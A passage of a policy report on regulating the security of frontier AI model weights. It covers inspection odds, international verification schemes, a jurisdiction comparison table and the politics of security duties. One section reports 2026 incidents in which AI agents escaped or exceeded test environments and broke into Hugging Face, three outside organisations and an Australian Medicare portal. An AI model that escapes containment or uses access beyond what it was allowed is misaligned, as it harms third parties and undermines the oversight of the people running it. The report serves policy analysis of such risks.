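The last column is the chance that the company pays a fine. It is lower than the chance of an inspection because the inspectors have to look in the right place, recognise the fault and persuade their superiors to act, and the fine has to survive an appeal. If each of these four steps succeeds half the time, a company inspected every year has only a 6 percent chance of paying. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine.

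These chances can be very small, as in health-data regulation. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, so 207 audits in two years reached about one in 10,000 a year, and even the audits that found serious problems seldom led to a review. Complaints and breach reports also lead to investigations, which makes the overall risk higher, but an organisation with no known breach had little reason to expect an investigation.

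There are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could inspect each one every year, and protected whistleblowers could report faults between inspections. This would probably improve security more than doubling the maximum fine, provided the fine is not trivial to begin with. Frequent inspections can also find faults before thieves exploit them.

Companies also respond to pressures outside this calculation. A public finding of bad security can drive away a developer's customers, and its managers may care about the danger for its own sake. Very large fines can also give staff a reason to hide a breach, so it is important to punish a concealed breach more severely than one reported promptly and honestly.

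### Checking another country's weight security

Governments might one day also want to check each other's security. An agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous models, for instance, would achieve little if a third party could steal one from either country. But each country's defences are meant to stop the other's intelligence service, among other attackers, and any inspection would give the inspecting country a chance to spy.

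*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to check each other's AI work. It mostly covers checks on the location of chips, the size of training runs and the testing of models, but several of its methods could be adapted to check the security of model weights.

Suppose each country agrees to keep its most capable model in an enclave with a limited outbound connection. The host first gives the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, which doesn't reveal the weights. Foreign inspectors then visit the data centre, count the chips, trace the cables that leave the enclave and install cameras at the exits. They also measure how much data can leave per second. If the connection is slow enough, copying the whole model through it would take months. The inspectors can confirm this without learning anything about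 how the model works.

For checks inside the computers, the inspectors and the host could agree on a small program and run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. The program could confirm that the file in use matches the fingerprint and that the stored copy is encrypted, then report only "yes" or "no". The inspectors would never see the weights, and the host could read the program in advance to make sure it sends out nothing else.

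Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It could check the chip's memory against the work that the host has declared, or control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They argue that where such technology isn't ready, giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for it. That access would also give inspectors more chances to spy, so governments that want checks to start earlier would have to accept a greater risk to their secrets.

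Several problems remain unsolved. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state, which could perhaps extract a chip's secret key and use it to forge the answers. Both countries would also have to trust the chips, the program and the measuring equipment, even though one of them may have built most of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart wrote that a data centre trusted by both sides would be very hard to achieve, and that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

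A fingerprint also shows only that a particular file is in the enclave, not that the host has no second copy in an ordinary server room elsewhere. Tracking all the country's advanced AI chips might not reveal a second copy, because a weight file can be stored on ordinary disks without such chips. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal one, at least in a country where people can safely report it.

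If the program returns a "no", a rival intelligence service also learns that the model is poorly protected. The two sides could agree to notify the host first and give it 30 days to fix the fault, but the other side would then have to accept a delay before learning that the agreement had been broken. Staged attacks, which are the best test within a single country, would be even harder to arrange between rivals, because neither government would want to reveal its most effective methods of breaking in or let the other practise on its best model.

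## Why expert support has not become uniform law

Most experts in the 2023 survey wanted AI companies to defend their models against spies, yet only the EU has a law in force that specifically requires frontier developers to protect their models. People offer several explanations. Companies pay for security, but much of the harm from a theft falls on others. Governments fear losing investment or a technological race. Experts agree on the aim but not on the level of protection. Regulators lack skilled staff with security clearances, federal and state governments divide the power to act, and lawmakers tend to wait until something goes wrong before acting.

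The table shows the conditions these explanations refer to. It includes Australia, which announced a plan for binding rules in November 2026. The entries on incentives are judgements based on each government's policies, and other observers might judge differently.

| Jurisdiction | Frontier developers hosted | Regulatory capacity | Main incentive | Strongest rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mistral AI | About 125 staff in the AI Office | Protect a large market that mostly uses foreign models | Duty to protect models and their infrastructure "adequately" |
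| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others | Attorney general and emergency office, without inspectors | Keep the industry and limit its risks | Developers must publish and follow their own framework |
| New York | None of the leaders | New office, paid for by developers | Protect residents | None until January 2027 |
| Illinois | None of the leaders | State agency, with private auditors from 2028 | Protect residents | None until January 2027 |
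| United States (federal) | Most of the world's leaders | Great expertise at the NSA and NIST, without a mandate over developers' security | Stay ahead of China | Export rules for chips, but no duty to protect weights |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | More than 100 specialists in an institute without enforcement powers | Attract data centres and protect essential services | General security duty for cloud companies |
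| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and others | Police and licensed assessors who can enter sites | Control networks and catch up with the United States | Graded protection of all networks |
| South Korea | Few if any above the legal threshold | Ministry that can enter premises | Build a domestic industry | Duty to reduce AI risks, and certified security for data centres |
| Japan | None of the leaders | No enforcement powers under its AI law | Encourage development and use | No AI security duty |
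| Australia | None of the leaders | AI Safety Institute, with a regulator planned | Attract data centres and regain public trust | Infrastructure law for some data centres, but no AI security duty |

### Who pays for security

Developers pay for security, while outsiders share the harm from a theft. This mismatch exists in every country, so it can't by itself explain why the EU has a security duty and Japan doesn't. It could explain why the laws that do pass are weak, if companies use their influence to remove the expensive requirements.

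CSIS found this pattern in the US states. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have bound operators of computing clusters as well as developers, and would have required a way to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from industry. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have made developers hire outside evaluators and hold back models that posed too great a risk, but the final version included neither duty. California's legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

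Security requirements met less resistance. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, and found security measures in all except an earlier proposal by Anthropic, which has since called for a security duty. Companies seem willing to accept a security clause as long as they can choose the level of security themselves.

Illinois fits the pattern less well because it kept its compulsory audit. It hosts none of the leading developers, so it had less to lose than California, but New York was in the same position and dropped its requirement for outside evaluation. Some developers also ask for binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.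 A company can sincerely want a rule that also binds its rivals and still lobby against a costly version of it. Cost therefore explains what the laws contain better than it explains which governments have them.

### Investment and the race with China

As an explanation, fear of falling behind applies best to the US federal government. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, and an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws. But the Action Plan also states that the country must prevent "malicious actors" from stealing its advanced technology. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has good reason to require its developers to secure their models, so fear of falling behind explains the administration's general dislike of regulation much better than it explains the lack of a security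 duty.

Weight theft may be low on the political agenda. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to the Associated Press. The list doesn't include model theft. Voters who care about data centres often worry about local effects that weight theft doesn't cause, such as higher electricity bills. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, and describe public concern about the centres' use of energy and water.

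California contradicts the investment explanation, because it has more of the industry to lose than any other state, yet it was the first of the three to legislate. China is competing with the United States in AI but still lets its police enter data centres, though its rules are general and predate frontier AI.

Australia is a newer exception. It plans binding rules even though it promotes itself as a prime location for data centres and OpenAI is involved in building a very large one near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reports that the home affairs minister and the head of the intelligence agency ASIO have also raised concerns that foreign states could use local data centres for interference. However, Australia has only announced its plan and could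 still weaken it if investors object.

Japan's law without penalties and South Korea's grace period for fines fit the explanation better. European officials have a related worry about access to American models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export order, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. A regulator that depends on another government for access may hesitate to confront that government's companies.

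### An agreed aim without an agreed level

Most of the laws do not specify a security level, which is consistent with the disagreement among experts. The EU requires "adequate" protection, and the final version of its Code of Practice omits RAND's SL3, which an earlier draft included. CSIS explains that EU legislators chose broad duties and left the details to the Code because generative AI was still new. The three US states let each developer set its own level.

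China set a security level in its graded protection scheme without waiting for experts to agree on one, and the US Commerce Department did the same in its abandoned conditions for data centres abroad. In both cases, officials wrote the technical rules without needing legislators to vote on them. Legislators may find it harder to agree on a level, because every group with an interest can object to it.

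The newest bills in the US Congress show that the dispute also concerns who should decide. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals put forward by 4 December. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make models meet safety standards set by the government and place government evaluators inside companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues describe powers to test and block models but mention no required level of protection for weights in any of the bills.

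### Too few qualified officials

The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff, whose work goes far beyond security. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led negotiations on the AI Act, told the news agency AFP that this was nowhere near enough for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agreed that the office needed many more people and more technical expertise. An office this small can ask companies for documents, but would struggle to test the defences of ten developers at once.

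Staff shortages, however, do little to explain which governments have a law. The United States probably has more officials with clearances and knowledge of foreign intelligence services than any other country in the table, yet it has no federal security duty. The UK built one of the strongest testing bodies in the world before passing a frontier AI law, while the EU wrote the duty first and recruited most of its specialists later. As in health-data regulation, a lack of staff mainly weakens enforcement.

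### Federal and state power

In the United States, the dispute over preemption has made a federal law harder to pass. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal standard that stopped states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from going further in three areas. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws. This removes one objection but may lose the bills support among Republicans who want a single national rule.

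The division of power has also helped, because without the states the United States would have no frontier AI laws at all. The EU divides power among its institutions and 27 member states and still has the strongest duty in the table, while the UK and Japan are much more centralised and have no law requiring developers to protect their weights. Federalism can therefore explain part of the delay in Congress, but not the differences between countries.

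### The agent incidents of 2026

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own, for example by searching the web or running programs. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems without permission. These incidents are a test of whether lawmakers mainly act after something goes wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the test prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. Bot Mutiny reports that an agent then escaped from the test environment and attacked the real platform. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in it on 21 July.

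According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that should have been contained but were badly configured. The earliest was in April.

The Australian case came to light much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails and text messages. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

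OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the break-in nine days after the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman earlier that month, about a week before the government received formal notice. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October.

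Broadly, the companies failed to separate their agents from other people's computers and were slow to notice what the agents were doing. The Australian case also exposed a gap in the law, because OpenAI could decide whether and when to report the break-in. None of the accounts describes a theft of model weights, but a company that overlooks an agent's break-in for weeks may also overlook someone copying a model.

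Lieu and a Republican colleague in the US Congress responded to OpenAI's admission by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act two days later, on 23 July. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that led to it.

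The attack can't have prompted other American bills. Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, but it grew out of their June draft, and its sponsors presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another House bill from 25 June, before any of the incidents became public. In August, however, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding containment rules to the FRONTIER Act because of the attack, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills.

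The White House obtained its voluntary accord with company leaders ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. According to Hashim and colleagues, its new Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The incidents can't fully explain this investigation, because Axios reported that the FTC had started it before OpenAI's admission. California's attorney general sued OpenAI 17 weeks after the admission, apparently without using the state's new AI law.

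The European Commission sent its August requests 34 days after OpenAI's admission. It could hardly have used its formal powers much earlier, since it gained them only on 2 August. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, the AI Office first judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. The British government tabled its clause on AI-related security incidents on 19 October, 90 days after the admission.

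Australia's response went furthest. On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the break-in and announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. One is to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which would cover models still in testing. Whether the EU's Act covers such models is in dispute. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties.

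The plan has no draft bill, thresholds or start date yet, and the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. It is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious harm by their models. HeadTopics states that the Medicare break-in violated no existing law, but the police said they did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The incidents explain the timing and much of the content of Australia's plan, though Information Age writes that they gave the government "more fuel" to legislate, which suggests the idea was not new. They can't explain the laws that came before them. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. CSIS also reports that after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, the White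 House began to consider reviewing models before release. Officials were responding to a demonstration of what a model could do, and did not yet know of any break-in.

Lawmakers also tend to respond to the most recent incident. Since July, they have proposed rules on containing agents, shutting systems down and reporting break-ins. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights since then, so lawmakers have paid less attention to protecting weights. Serious damage from a stolen model would probably push them towards binding rules, as the 2003 blackout did for the electricity industry.

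### Which explanations survive

No single explanation fits all ten jurisdictions. Companies' objections to cost best explain which provisions were dropped from the US state bills, and disagreement about how much security to require explains the vague wording in many places. Incidents help to explain Australia's plan and the recent activity in Congress. Fear of losing investment fits the US federal government and Japan, but California and Australia are counterexamples. A shortage of qualified staff and the division of power explain delays better than they explain whether a government imposes a security duty.

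Ten cases are too few to prove any cause, especially with six explanations to choose from. The cases also aren't independent. New York and Illinois used much of California's text, and many of the same companies and experts advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic. Anyone judging a government's "main incentive" already knows what the government did, which makes it easy to find an incentive that fits. Single decisions can also change the results. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024, California's row would look quite different, even though the state's industry, officials and voters would have been the same.

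### Do strict rules spread?

The laws could become more alike if companies or other governments adopted the strictest rules. For example, other US states adopted California's strict limits on car exhaust, and Congress later moved the national standard towards them. The political scientist David Vogel called this process the "California effect". The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide influence of EU rules the "Brussels effect". This influence is strongest when a company can't easily maintain a separate version of its product for Europe.

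One jurisdiction's security rules may change how developers protect their models everywhere. A developer can show a different privacy notice to Europeans alone, but guarding a copy of a model in Frankfurt does little good if a thief can take an identical copy from Texas. A developer that takes Article 55 of the EU AI Act seriously therefore has to protect every copy of a model it sells in Europe, wherever that copy is stored. It can avoid this by keeping the model off the European market. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU new models that could handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation.

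CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why frontier AI laws resemble one another. It notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order came before the EU had settled its rules for these models, and that most US state bills still use the order's computing threshold. Some of the same experts were also involved in both places. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the work on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and a report that California's governor had commissioned.

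The evidence for copying between US states is much stronger. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill were quickly brought closer to it. The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act used the same main elements and added independent verification organizations, which Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted into law. More states may follow, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

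But the rule that spread was moderate. New York gave up stricter provisions as its text became more like California's. The states also copied the gap that leaves most thefts of weights unreported. Illinois, however, strengthened the text it copied by adding a yearly audit. A law that sets a real security level could spread in the same way once a jurisdiction passes one.

### Would developers move their weights?

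The opposite prediction is that developers will store their models wherever the rules are weakest. This would be technically easy, since a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Running a model there would be harder, because a busy service needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and often an American export licence.

Companies have moved parts of their business to avoid technology rules before. In 1999, the American company RSA set up an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption that US export rules largely prevented it from selling abroad. In 2018, shortly before the EU's data protection regulation took effect, Facebook transferred the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America from its Irish company to its American one so that the regulation wouldn't cover them. Microsoft, by contrast,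 extended the regulation's main rights to consumers worldwide that year.

The closest evidence on whether AI developers go abroad to avoid rules concerns chips. Lau and colleagues note that Chinese developers could rent restricted American chips abroad until November 2026. This doesn't show that anyone moved a model to escape a security duty, and no documented case of that is known.

Moving the weights would also achieve little under the laws that cover frontier developers most directly. Article 55 applies to providers and the models they sell in Europe, California's framework duty applies to the developer, and Australia's plan would apply to companies that want to operate there. A developer that moved its weights to a country without AI rules would still have the same duties to these governments. It could avoid rules that apply to a place, such as South Korea's for data centres or the site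 rules in the British Bill, but it would still need a suitable building elsewhere.

Developers don't normally publish where they keep their weights, so an unannounced move could go unnoticed. The European Commission could detect one more easily than outsiders, because it could ask signatories of the Code of Practice for their registers of weight locations and compare them with earlier versions.
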